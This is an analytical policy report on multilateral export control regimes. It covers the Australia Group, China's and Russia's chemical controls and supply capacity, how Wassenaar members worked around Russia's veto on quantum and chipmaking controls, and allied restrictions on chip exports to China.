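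The groups that include Russia do better than the Australia Group at publishing guidance. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and Wassenaar have both explained at length how to apply export controls, and officials in non-member countries value this guidance. The Australia Group publishes very little beyond a handbook to its control lists, which the United States maintains.

### Like-mindedness or the permanent chair

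Brockmann attributes the Australia Group's continuity to both its permanent chair and its like-minded membership. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime rotated their chairs before and after 2022, but their members stopped agreeing on statements only after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The change in political relations therefore explains these failures better than rotating chairs do.

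An inclusive group can still comment publicly if its chair, rather than the group, issues the statement. Wassenaar's chair published one on the 2023 plenary, Brockmann and Héau report, although Russia is a member. But an inclusive group would have trouble criticising a member or sharing intelligence about it. The Australia Group can criticise Russia and share intelligence about it only because Russia is not a member.

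The permanent chair probably contributes more to routine work. The same officials can follow a proposal for several years, and a secretariat can keep business moving between meetings. Other groups could copy part of this arrangement, and France already runs a permanent point of contact for the missile regime. The drawbacks are that Australia does most of the work and other members may leave the agenda to it. Australia seems willing to continue. In *40th Anniversary of the Australia Group*, its foreign minister, Wong (2025), called the group part of the governing Labor Party's "proud legacy".

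A permanent chair would be harder to establish in a group with rivals, since every member would have to trust one government with the job indefinitely. In 2023 the Missile Technology Control Regime apparently could not agree even on a chair for the following year. Australia's long tenure as chair is therefore partly a result of the group's like-mindedness, as well as a separate advantage. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has kept updating its lists with a rotating chair and with both Russia and China as members, so list updates depend less on like-mindedness or a permanent chair.

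## What China and Russia supply and control outside the Australia Group

The Australia Group's rules do not bind China or Russia, so a buyer refused by the group's members may be able to order the same goods from a Chinese or Russian company. How much this matters depends on the share of listed items that the two countries can make (*f* in the earlier model) and the share of the group's controls that they apply voluntarily (*g*). China can probably make most of the listed items. It has written many of the controls into its own law, but its enforcement has been weaker than its rules. With Russia, the main concern is the state's own conduct.

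### What the two countries can make

China has the world's largest chemical industry, with more than 40 per cent of global sales by industry estimates, while Russia has a few per cent. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires governments to declare plants that make or handle certain chemicals. Huang cites a March 2008 report in which China counted 1,855 declared industrial facilities, about a third of the total for all parties to the treaty.

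These figures show the size of the industry but not which listed items it can produce. Many precursors have ordinary uses, and a country with a broad chemical industry can make most of them. The same is true of much of the listed equipment. The Arms Control Association gives reactors, storage tanks, pumps and valves as chemical examples, and fermenters and freeze-drying equipment as biological ones. Chinese companies make all of these. It is less certain whether China can make the newest machines on the lists, such as automated peptide synthesizers. Russia makes many basic chemicals but depends more on imported laboratory equipment.

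Pathogens are different because a supplier needs only a laboratory that keeps a sample, not an industry. Many countries outside the Australia Group could therefore supply them, and admitting China and Russia would bring in only some of these potential suppliers.

The Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls* describes China and Russia as potential major suppliers of listed goods, limited only by the chemical and biological weapons treaties. The description is right about their capacity to supply these goods but omits their national export controls.

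### What the chemical treaty already requires

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules according to how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Parties may export Schedule 1 chemicals, which include weapon agents, only to other parties and only for a few purposes such as medical research. They may not export Schedule 2 chemicals to states outside the treaty. For Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large quantities, a buyer outside the treaty must provide a government certificate stating how they will be used.

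Most of these trade rules concern sales to states outside the treaty, and only a handful of those remain. Iran and Russia are parties, and Syria joined in 2013. A Chinese company can therefore sell a Schedule 3 chemical to an Iranian buyer without breaking the treaty's trade rules, unless the company is helping to make a weapon. The schedules also omit processing equipment and many of the precursors on the Australia Group's lists.

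### China's lists

China first wrote rules for chemical exports to prepare for ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its 1995 regulations covered the convention's chemicals, and in June 1998 it added ten dual-use chemicals that the convention does not list. In 2002 it added more chemicals, along with equipment and technology for making them, and issued separate regulations for biological items. These additions brought Chinese law closer to the Australia Group's lists, which China had no obligation to follow.

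Huang describes two licensing channels. The office that implements the convention handles applications for the treaty's chemicals and the ten added in 1998, while the Ministry of Commerce handles the 2002 additions. Exports of Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals also need approval from the State Council, China's cabinet, although such applications are rare.

China has since combined most of its dual-use rules. Regulations with a single control list took effect in December 2024, replacing the separate rules for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological dual-use goods. A 2020 export control law also lets officials require a licence for unlisted goods that could contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

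Sources differ on how closely China's controls match the Australia Group's. Chinese officials had told Huang by 2012 that their chemical controls were in line with the group's lists. The Arms Control Association wrote in 2021 that China and Russia controlled some of the listed items but not all. Both statements could have been accurate when made, because the group added 24 precursors in 2020, and a country that matched the older list would have fallen behind unless it added them too. It is unclear how many of the additions since 2020 China has adopted.

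In its passage on the supplier groups, the Chinese government's 2021 white paper, reprinted by China Daily, says that China updates its nuclear lists in step with the Nuclear Suppliers Group and that it referred to the missile regime's guidelines and list when drafting its own. On the Australia Group, the passage mentions only six rounds of consultation, which covered chemical and biological non-proliferation, the two treaties and the group's operation. China had good reason to mention a close match between its lists and the group's, so the omission suggests that they may differ but does not prove it.

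Even if China's control lists were identical to the Australia Group's, its licensing would not be equivalent to a member's, because China does not receive the members' notices of refused sales. A Chinese official might approve a sale in good faith without knowing that Germany had turned down the same buyer a month earlier. Consultations every few years cannot replace these notices.

### Russia's rules

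Russia has had a general export control law since 1999 and keeps its own lists of chemical and biological items. The Arms Control Association describes these lists as only partly covering the items on the Australia Group's lists, and the little public evidence available is consistent with that. Fuller lists would give only limited reassurance to governments that distrust the Russian state itself, because a licensing system stops only the exports that the state wants to stop.

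### Sales to weapons programmes

The clearest Chinese cases involve Iran in the 1990s and early 2000s. In May 1997 the United States sanctioned two Chinese companies, a Hong Kong company and five Chinese citizens for knowingly helping Iran's chemical weapons programme. American officials said they had no evidence that the Chinese government was involved. In January 2002 the United States sanctioned two more Chinese companies and a businessman over transfers to Iran of goods on the Australia Group's lists. China issued its new chemical and biological export rules later that year, so foreign pressure may have helped prompt them.

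American accusations were not always right. In 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying thiodiglycol and other chemical weapon ingredients to Iran, but an inspection in Saudi Arabia found none. Sanctions are also weaker evidence than a criminal conviction, because the government that imposes them does not have to prove its case in court or publish its intelligence.

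The Chinese sales fit a pattern of weak enforcement better than a policy of arming Iran. Huang found that Chinese investigators often acted only after the United States, Britain or the European Union gave them intelligence. By 2012 the government had publicised only four or five penalties for export violations of any kind. Chemical plants were difficult to inspect because they were numerous and spread out, and small and medium-sized companies remained a problem.

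But a government may choose to enforce its controls weakly. Huang also reports that officials seemed unwilling to investigate large and influential state-owned companies. The Australia Group's exchanges between customs officers and prosecutors might help a member that lacks inspectors and needs training and money. Membership would do less to give a government a reason to stop protecting powerful exporters.

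Australia Group members have had enforcement failures too. In the 1980s, a network of Western suppliers helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. Brockmann writes that the exposure of this network led to much stricter controls. Membership in a like-minded group does not prevent illegal sales, although it gave members a forum in which to respond to them.

Recent public cases involving Chinese suppliers and chemical weapons are harder to find. In April 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned people and companies in Iran and China over purchases of ingredients for missile propellant, including sodium perchlorate. The case shows that Chinese chemicals still reach foreign weapons programmes, but it concerns missiles, which the Australia Group does not cover.

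In 1995 the United States sanctioned Anatoly Kuntsevich, a retired Russian general who had headed his country's committee on chemical disarmament. Russian authorities suspected him of arranging a shipment of precursors to Syria. They had dismissed him the year before, which suggests he was not carrying out state policy, but his former position shows how close to the government a supplier could be.

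Chloropicrin, the choking agent at issue in Ukraine, is a Schedule 3 chemical that farmers use to treat soil. In June 2026 the Australia Group called for strict export controls on it but named no supplier. No clear public evidence shows where any chloropicrin used in Ukraine came from. Stricter licensing elsewhere could help if Russia imports it, but export controls would achieve little if Russia makes it at home. Because Russia belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's trade rules for Schedule 3 chemicals do not stop other countries from selling it chloropicrin.

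### How other countries adopt the lists

Non-members have a legal reason to use the Australia Group's lists or similar ones. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state actors, requires "appropriate effective" controls on exports and on goods passing through a state's territory. It does not require governments to use the Australia Group's lists, but they are a convenient way to comply.

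According to Brockmann, most countries that have introduced controls since then use some version of these lists. Some consult them when writing their own, and others copy the European Union's combined list. Copying saves a small licensing office from deciding which valves or toxins matter, but the country falls behind unless it keeps copying the updates. The European Union and the United States run training programmes that help with both tasks.

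A country can go further and become an adherent, a status that the Australia Group created in 2014. The members don't vote on a country's declaration or check whether the country follows it. Kazakhstan was the only adherent until 2025. Chile announced in 2022 that it intended to adhere but had not formally done so by mid-2025.

Brockmann gives several reasons for the slow start. Some governments may see adherence as second-class membership, while others believe that the treaty controls already meet their obligations. The benefits are also unclear. Kazakhstan receives offers of help and briefings on list changes, but the group's website does not list what adherents can expect. Adherence also does not guarantee later membership.

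The small number of adherents therefore understates the Australia Group's influence. The group says it engages with about 50 non-members a year, and its contacts in 2012 and 2013 included China. Enforcement of the lists matters most for these countries, and neither a declaration of adherence nor a copied law shows that officials enforce them.

Wider adoption of the Australia Group's controls helps even if China and Russia stay outside. Buyers often use trading companies in third countries to hide where goods are going, and a licence requirement in those countries gives officials a chance to notice. This makes indirect purchases harder, though it does not prevent direct sales from Chinese producers.

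### China's objection to closed groups

China has taken its complaint about export controls to the United Nations. In 2021 it proposed its first resolution there on "peaceful uses" of technology, which was also its first arms-control proposal there in 30 years, according to China Daily (2021). The text asserted that all countries have a right to exchange equipment and technology for peaceful purposes and called for existing export-control groups to be open and transparent. China's representative complained of unreasonable restrictions on developing countries' access to technology when introducing the next draft in 2022, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Considers Constraints on Dual-Use Technology Exports*.

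The General Assembly adopted the 2022 resolution with 88 votes in favour, fewer than half of the UN's 193 members. It adopted a third resolution in December 2024. No Australia Group member voted for any of the three, and Argentina moved from abstaining to voting against in 2024. In early December 2026 the assembly adopted a fourth. 万 and 曹 (2026), in *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向*, quoted a Chinese spokesman who welcomed what he called another high vote and criticised countries for building a technological "iron curtain".

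When China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs explained its 2024 draft, it accepted that necessary export controls help prevent proliferation and proposed that governments consider drawing up guiding principles where appropriate. The dispute is largely over who writes the rules and whether they restrict more trade than they need to.

The Australia Group's members reply that the two weapons treaties require them to prevent dangerous exports and that their guidelines forbid them to obstruct harmless trade. The limited evidence on licensing supports this, since the United States approved almost every application to export precursors around 1990. But licensing hinders trade even when few applications are refused, because some buyers never apply and others lose time waiting for a licence. The reply also does not address the complaint that countries outside the group are affected by rules they had no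 part in writing.

Votes for China's resolutions don't reliably show whether a country opposes the Australia Group. Kazakhstan supported all three resolutions from 2021 to 2024 while following the group's guidelines as an adherent. Brockmann attributes much of the support to broader grievances over sanctions, national export controls and particular licensing decisions, many of them unrelated to chemical weapons.

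Russia and South Africa voted for the 2022 resolution even though both belong to the other three supplier groups. The Elcano Royal Institute accuses some governments of a double standard for criticising only the groups they do not belong to. Their behaviour suggests that membership can soften a government's objections to a particular group without changing its view of export controls in general. Admitting China to the Australia Group might therefore reduce its criticism of the group, but it would also give China a veto.

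A universal agreement would avoid the charge of exclusiveness. It would also include the governments that members suspect of seeking weapons, and if it worked by consensus, any of them could block a new control. The institute considers universal membership unworkable partly for this reason. The General Assembly could adopt principles without unanimity, but governments would not have to follow them.

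### Whether an outsider could unravel the group

Even if China's controls are good, competition from outside the Australia Group could tempt members to relax their own. *Cascading noncompliance* (Bunte, Gertz and Zeitz 2022) describes how this happened in export finance. Governments often support their exporters by lending money to foreign buyers, and in the 1970s they competed by offering ever cheaper loans. Since 1978 an informal agreement among mostly rich countries has set minimum interest rates and maximum repayment periods. China never joined, and by 2018 it was providing about as much export-related finance as the G7 countries combined.

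Bunte and colleagues use a simple model to explain how the damage spreads. A member's payoff from following the rules is

Payoff = benefit − cost − Σ<sub>j</sub> (exposure to country *j* × noncompliance by country *j*)

where exposure is the share of a member's competition that comes from country *j*, and noncompliance is 1 if that country ignores the rules and 0 if it follows them. In their example, the benefit is 1 and the direct cost 0.5. Korea, Canada and France are members, and China is outside.

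| Stage | Korea's payoff | Canada's and France's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| China accounts for 20 per cent of each member's exposure | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| China's share of Korea's exposure rises to 60 per cent | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Korea stops complying | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Canada and France give up in the last stage because Korea, which accounts for 40 per cent of their exposure, has stopped following the rules. They face no more competition from China then than in the first stage.

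The real members followed a similar order. Japan and South Korea, whose export markets most resembled China's, moved first. By 2017, traditional export credits made up only about 3 per cent of the finance from Japan's main export lender. Canada, New Zealand and others then expanded their own programmes. Austria, which competed only moderately with China, cut the share of Austrian content it required in a project from 50 to 25 per cent, and its officials pointed to more generous European competitors.

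These governments moved business into investment loans and other products that the agreement did not cover, which defeated its purpose without openly breaking its limits on interest rates and repayment periods. The evidence is fairly strong on the order of events but weaker on the cause. The study relies heavily on interviews and officials' statements. Its measure of the second group's exposure averages competition from China, Japan and South Korea, so it cannot separate the effect of Chinese competition from that of other members' defections.

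The Australia Group has some of the same weaknesses. It cannot punish a member, and companies outside the group can win the sales that its members forgo. A government could also license doubtful sales more readily, which would evade the group's purpose without breaking a rule.

A cascade is less likely in the chemical trade. Loan terms can affect almost any large export, whereas members refuse few sales of controlled chemicals and equipment. Most of their companies therefore lose little business to China because of the rules, apart from customers who do not want to wait for a licence. A government that approves a suspicious sale also risks helping to arm an enemy, which is far more serious than subsidising a loan too generously.

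China's own controls reduce the pressure further. In the model, an outsider ignores the rules completely, but China applies many of the Australia Group's controls. If China followed half the rules in the example, it would count as 0.5 instead of 1. Korea's payoff in the second stage would then be 0.2, so Korea would keep complying and the cascade would never start.

The Australia Group has kept adding items to its lists despite the growth of China's chemical industry, so it shows no public sign of a similar breakdown. Competition from China is more likely to slow new controls than to undo existing ones, although a gradual loosening of licensing would be harder to detect.

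## What members did when Russia blocked the Wassenaar Arrangement

Outsiders seldom learn which proposals Russia or China has blocked in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The effect of a veto is easier to see in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and advanced dual-use goods, including chipmaking equipment. Of the two countries, only Russia is a member. After Russia blocked proposed controls there, many of the other members wrote them into their own laws, which are public.

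### From CoCom to Wassenaar

The United States and its allies created CoCom in 1949 to restrict trade with the Soviet Union. *The Reincarnation of CoCom* (Lipson 1999) reports that it grew to 17 members: the NATO states except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. About 20 staff worked in an annex of the American embassy in Paris, and members consulted weekly. A government that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc had to notify the other members and get their unanimous approval.

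| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1949–94 | Since 1996 |
| Members | 17 Western and allied states | 42 states, including Russia |
| Target | Soviet bloc and China | None named |
| Sale of a listed item | Any member could veto a sale to a target | Each government decides for itself |
| Change to the lists | Every member must agree | Every member must agree |

Wassenaar's members gave up the power to block each other's sales, which had once been used to keep goods from a rival. They kept a veto only over common decisions, so a single member can stop new items from being added to the control list.

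CoCom's members also disagreed. Smith and Udis (2001), in *New Challenges to Arms Export Control*, describe a recurring dispute between the United States and its allies over whether to deny the Soviet bloc only military technology or to weaken its whole economy. After the Cold War, several members resented American dominance of the group and worried about lost business. The United States also came to think that the embargo was holding back market reform in Russia. In November 1993 the members agreed to close CoCom, which ended on 31 March 1994. They founded its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in July 1996. Until then, each government applied the old controls at its own discretion, and some called this period "NoCom".

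Russia's admission was the hardest issue in the negotiations. The United States wanted Russia to give up agreed sales of submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft to Iran, and in December 1994 it reportedly pressed to found the group without Russia. European governments refused because they thought such a group would be neither effective nor legitimate. The United States accepted Russian participation in June 1995.

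The first plenary, in April 1996, then broke down over when a government should report a sale that another member had already refused. The other delegations wanted the government to report it when issuing the licence, but Russia resisted reporting it before the sale was complete. Russia gave way in July. The final rule gives a government 60 days after approving a sale to inform any member that refused an essentially identical one in the previous three years. Lipson quotes a press report that Russia had insisted on using other members' refusals, which were meant as warnings, to find customers for its own exports.

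The members gained a common list that applied to Russia, a major arms exporter, and to several former members of the Soviet bloc. This mattered most for tanks, aircraft and other weapons that Russia could have sold in place of a Western supplier, and less for advanced electronics, which Russia mostly wanted to buy. Because the founding document says the arrangement is not directed against any state, other countries could also copy its lists without joining an embargo.

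China did not join the Wassenaar Arrangement. Smith and Udis thought the five permanent members of the UN Security Council were the natural group to control arms sales, since they were few and dominated much of the market. The five had begun talks and drawn up guidelines, but China stopped cooperating after the United States decided to sell F-16 fighters to Taiwan.

### What Russia has blocked

Brockmann and Héau write that Russia reportedly blocked American proposals to control some quantum technologies. In March 2023 the Netherlands announced national controls on advanced chipmaking equipment and said it would propose them to Wassenaar, but its trade minister warned that Russia might block them. According to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a Russian veto kept members from agreeing on several new list entries in 2025.

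Russia has also delayed the admission of new members. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) quotes a Montenegrin government document, according to which Russia has obstructed admissions "for some time". Montenegro, a NATO member, began trying to join about ten years earlier. The European Commission reported that a participating country had blocked Albania too, but did not name it.

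Some of the delay would have happened even without Russia's objections. Brockmann and Héau note that members had discussed controls on emerging technologies for several years, and that the technology can change before they agree on a definition. Russia's reasons for particular objections are unclear.

Wassenaar members have changed the control lists repeatedly since Russia invaded Ukraine, so Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* overstates the deadlock when it describes the group as long at an impasse. In 2023 they added controls on equipment for making certain electronic components and clarified entries on sonar, encryption and rocket propulsion. At the plenary of 3–4 December 2025 they updated entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. They also stopped controlling certain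 temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports these changes. It mentions risky arms flows to "areas of conflict" but not the war in Ukraine. As in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, members have continued to pass narrow technical changes but have struggled to agree on anything more ambitious. Russia seems to use its veto selectively, which makes the Arrangement more useful than "impasse" suggests but leaves it weakest on the newest technologies.

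South Korea took over as chair in January 2026. In August, Molnár spoke for the secretariat at a conference on the Arms Trade Treaty and offered the group's lists and guidance to non-members (*General Debate Statement*, 2026). Members scheduled their next plenary, which would also mark the group's 30th anniversary, for December 2026. Its results were not yet public early that month.

### How other members adopted the blocked controls

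Export controls on quantum computers are an example of the workaround. Government experts first discuss a technical definition inside Wassenaar. If Russia objects, the text cannot enter the common list, but the other governments can still use it in their own export controls. The definition that many governments now use starts at 34 working qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and sets a maximum error rate that depends on the size of the machine.

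Spain imposed export controls on quantum computers in 2023, and France, Britain and Canada followed in 2024. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* lists Italy, Germany, the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden among the other EU states with national controls on emerging technologies.

On 6 September 2024 the United States gave other governments a reason to join them. Its new rule required American exporters to get a licence to send quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment, certain 3D printers for metal parts, or the technology for gate-all-around transistors, a design for the most advanced chips, to any country. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* notes that this included Australia, Canada and Britain, which are normally exempt.

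The same rule waived the licence requirement for countries with equivalent controls. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS issues new advanced tech controls including for quantum chips* (2024) reports that the Commerce Department published a table of qualifying countries. A government that adopted the common text could therefore make it easier for its companies and laboratories to buy American equipment. This required neither Russia's permission nor a treaty negotiated by the United States.

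The United States also limited the disruption by giving companies until 5 November 2024 to comply for quantum items going to most Wassenaar members. Mondaq's *Commerce implements export controls on semiconductor additive manufacturing and quantum computing items* notes that the extra time did not apply to exports to Malta, Russia or Ukraine. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee can count as an export under American law, so the rule also exempted many foreign staff who already had access.

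| Date | What governments did |
|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Spain, France, Britain and Canada control quantum computers nationally |
| 6 September 2024 | The United States requires licences worldwide but exempts countries with matching controls |
| 23 May 2025 | EU states report that they have all promised to control additional items |
| 15 November 2025 | The EU's expanded list takes effect |
| 20 November 2026 | A second EU expansion takes effect, with more chipmaking equipment |
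| 1 December 2026 | Planned start of further British controls |

Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues Rule on Implementation of Export Controls on Several Advanced Technologies* describes the American rule as largely aimed at stopping China and other adversaries from advancing in artificial intelligence. Wassenaar could not have adopted that aim openly, because its members promised not to direct the arrangement against any state. But the technical text names no country, so a government can adopt it without publicly taking a position on China.

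### How the EU changed its own list

The European Union had a harder legal problem. Its member states, not the Commission, belong to Wassenaar, and the Commission says it has no general power to create EU-wide export controls by itself. EU law does let the Commission update the common list to match commitments that member states have accepted as members of the supplier groups. In practice, this had meant copying the groups' decisions.

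The European Commission took a broader view in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated these commitments as sufficient, even though Wassenaar had not added the items to its own list.

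The law's wording gives this interpretation some support, because it refers to commitments that states have accepted as members and does not explicitly require the whole group to have agreed to them. The argument is weaker for Cyprus, the only EU state that does not belong to Wassenaar. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to object, after which the update took effect on 15 November 2025. Hogan Lovells explains that a new "500" series of codes marks the items that the supplier groups had not agreed on.

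The Commission used the same method again on 14 September 2026, when it announced an update that combined decisions from the supplier groups with further promises by member states (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, 2026). The new entries include machines that clean wafers (the discs that manufacturers cut into chips) one at a time, and equipment for inspecting the masks used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on a chip. AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) also lists equipment for depositing the metals molybdenum and ruthenium. The update took effect on 20 November.

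The exception is therefore becoming routine. In July 2026 the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) requested five more years of the power to amend the list and described member states' own commitments as one basis for using it. This method avoids Russia's veto, but it also depends on consensus, so a single EU member could still block it. All 27 states accepted the commitments, and a refusal by even one would have undermined the Commission's legal argument.

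### Speed, gaps and countries left out

The workaround produced controls that Wassenaar had failed to produce, but the EU's common list did not cover the blocked items until 14 months after the American rule did. The normal route was no faster, since the list changes that the supplier groups had agreed in 2024 entered EU law on the same day as the controls on the blocked items.

Before November 2025, differences between member states' export controls were a serious weakness in the EU. More than half of the member states had added their own controls, and Hogan Lovells found that national lists could differ in wording, legal form and coverage. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) describes the risk of "forum shopping", in which a company moves an item to an EU country that does not control it and exports it from there.

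EU law already offered a partial remedy. Member states can require licences for items on each other's national lists, and the Commission publishes a compilation of these lists, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). The expanded EU list goes further because it binds every member state. Controls can still differ from those of other countries when one government updates first. Britain, for example, laid its latest changes before Parliament on 3 November 2026. They combine decisions by the supplier groups with extra controls on chipmaking equipment and advanced computing, according to the official notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

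This approach also divided Wassenaar's members into two tiers. The first American list of exempt countries consisted of close Western European allies plus Australia and Japan, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Qualms About Quantum*. India, South Korea and South Africa were not on it, although they had the same vote in Wassenaar as the listed countries. They could qualify by matching the controls, but the United States decided whether they had done so.

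Countries that copy the EU's list may adopt the blocked items without taking part in these discussions. This extends the controls well beyond the states that wrote them and strengthens China's complaint that a few governments make rules for everyone else.

How much the missing Russian controls matter depends on what Russia can make, the share *f* in the earlier model. Russia is not an important supplier of advanced chipmaking equipment, so the other members lose little if it refuses to control exports. Controls adopted without Russia would be much less effective for missiles or combat aircraft, which Russia sells in competition with other members. China's absence leaves a bigger gap in quantum technology because China builds its own quantum computers, but it was already outside Wassenaar before Russia used its veto.

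Longer lists also do little to stop buyers from obtaining goods through intermediaries. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky said Russia used 549 weapons containing nearly 103,000 foreign-made components in a single overnight attack in October 2025, according to WorldECR. Such components reach Russia through trading networks in places such as China, Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and Turkey, and Turkey is a member of Wassenaar.

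The workaround has reduced the value of Russia's veto, because other members can control an item under their own laws even when Russia keeps it off the common list. It may also give both sides less reason to compromise. If governments routinely adopt important new controls outside Wassenaar, it could become mainly a place to maintain older entries. So far, however, the workaround has depended on Wassenaar, because governments adopted controls on items that members had already proposed and discussed there. SIPRI found no significant effort to dismantle the group.

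### The missile regime

A second case is the Missile Technology Control Regime, which issued no statements in 2022 or 2023. Brockmann and Héau say that Russia prevented agreement on statements and future chairs in the groups it belongs to. Governments were volunteering to chair, but Russia appeared willing to accept very few of them. Brazil ended up chairing both the missile regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group for overlapping periods.

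Wassenaar has had less trouble choosing a chair. Its plenary chairs from 2023 to 2026 came from India, Italy, Japan and South Korea, three of which had imposed sanctions on Russia. The countries are in alphabetical order if South Korea counts as "Korea", which suggests that members take turns. A fixed rotation could easily help other groups avoid an annual argument over the chair, although they would need consensus to introduce it.

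The missile regime has continued its technical work and its contacts with other countries. Eleven non-members attended a technical meeting in Oslo in June 2023, and Cyprus became the regime's fourth adherent that year, which Russia could not veto. The EU's 2026 update drew on decisions the other three supplier groups made in 2025 but apparently on none by the missile regime, which suggests that the regime agreed on few or no list changes that year.

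### A new group or the old one

In January 2024, American and EU officials discussed excluding Russia from Wassenaar or carrying on without it. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) reports the idea under the name "Wassenaar minus one", citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. Russia could block its own expulsion, so the others would probably have to leave and found a new group, as CoCom's members did in the 1990s. That took more than two years, even though relations with Russia were much better then.

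A smaller change would be to keep the existing four groups and add a fifth for advanced technologies. This group could do things that matching national lists cannot. Wassenaar's rule on reporting refused sales covers only items on its lists, so the new group could set up a similar exchange for the items Russia blocked, with a no-undercut policy. Members could also decide together which countries qualify for easier trade, instead of leaving the choice to the United States.

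The Global Export Control Coalition, a group of 39 states formed in 2022, is a precedent for a new group without Russia, but it also shows the risk of relying on one leader. SIPRI describes it as a forum for implementing arms embargoes on Russia and Belarus. Western states coordinated their embargoes on Russia less closely in 2025, after American policy changed. Leaving Russia out of a new group would not prevent similar disagreements among its members.

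The best reason to keep Wassenaar is that it does work a group for chips or quantum computers would not. It covers conventional weapons, which Russia exports, and reviews thousands of technical details that many countries use in their own laws. It also holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries, by Molnár's count. A split could leave those countries with two competing lists. It could also harden opposition in China. According to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), people there already regard Wassenaar as hostile and humiliating, and it has encouraged self-reliance in defence technology.

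Brockmann and Héau add that critics tend to judge Wassenaar by how well it serves national security in great-power competition, but its members founded it to prevent destabilising build-ups of arms. Its poor record on chip controls is therefore a better reason to handle those controls elsewhere than to abolish the arrangement. Smith and Udis also argue for several overlapping groups, each with members suited to its subject, because a rule that works in one can spread to the others.

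A fifth group would still have to choose a voting rule. If it copied the consensus rule, any ally with a large chip industry could block a control that threatened its sales. Majority voting would avoid this, but such an ally might then decide not to join.

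## How the coalition restricting chips to China is held together

The United States writes its own rules restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, presses allies to match them, and sometimes claims the power to control exports by the allies' companies itself. The states that impose these restrictions have not formed a fifth supplier group, and they have no membership list, common control list or vote. Russia and China cannot veto the restrictions, but the allies still disagree about whose companies should give up sales.

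### Where a few companies control production

Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of steps, some of which only a handful of companies can perform. In lithography, a machine uses light to print the circuit pattern on a silicon wafer. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. The previous generation, deep ultraviolet immersion machines, can still make fairly advanced chips if the manufacturer prints each layer several times.

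| Production step | Main companies outside China | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML; Nikon | Netherlands; Japan |
| Depositing, etching and measuring layers | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA; Tokyo Electron | United States; Japan |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC; Samsung; Intel | Taiwan; South Korea; United States |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |

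These companies also depend on one another. ASML buys optics from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German, and makes some of its light sources in California.

Rivals can make few of the most advanced tools, so *f* in the earlier model is low, which favours a like-minded club. But a government can cut off supply alone only where its companies are the sole suppliers for a step in chipmaking. If the United States stops Lam Research from selling an etching machine, a Chinese buyer can try Japan's Tokyo Electron. The allies therefore need each other most where their companies compete, which is also where each has the most to lose if the others keep selling.

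Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines were easy to restrict because the Wassenaar Arrangement already listed them, so the Dutch government only had to withhold a licence. China has been unable to buy them since 2019, according to *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Immersion machines and many other tools were harder to restrict because governments first had to place them under export control.

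### From American rules to allied ones

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips, and equipment for making advanced chips, to China. It also required American citizens and companies to get a licence before helping Chinese plants make such chips. The rules immediately restricted Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, but left ASML and Tokyo Electron largely free to sell from the Netherlands and Japan. In January 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments reached an understanding with Washington on controls of their own, but the three governments never published its text.

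| Date | Government | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Controls AI chips, chipmaking tools and American help to advanced Chinese plants |
| July 2023 | Japan | Requires licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for newer immersion machines and some other tools |
| October 2023 | United States | Tightens the chip limits and claims control over some sales of older ASML machines |
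| September 2024 | Netherlands | Requires its own licences for those older machines |
| December 2024 | United States | Controls high-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made tools, with exemptions for some allies |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Adds more measuring and inspection equipment |
| November 2025 and November 2026 | European Union | Adds chipmaking equipment to the common list |

The controls on ASML's older machines illustrate this method. In October 2023 the United States claimed control over sales of two immersion models to Chinese plants that made advanced chips, because the machines contained some American parts. Eleven months later the Dutch government brought both models under its own licensing. The sales remained controlled, as the United States wanted, but ASML could now apply to The Hague instead of Washington, so the Dutch government regained the power to decide on the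 company's exports.

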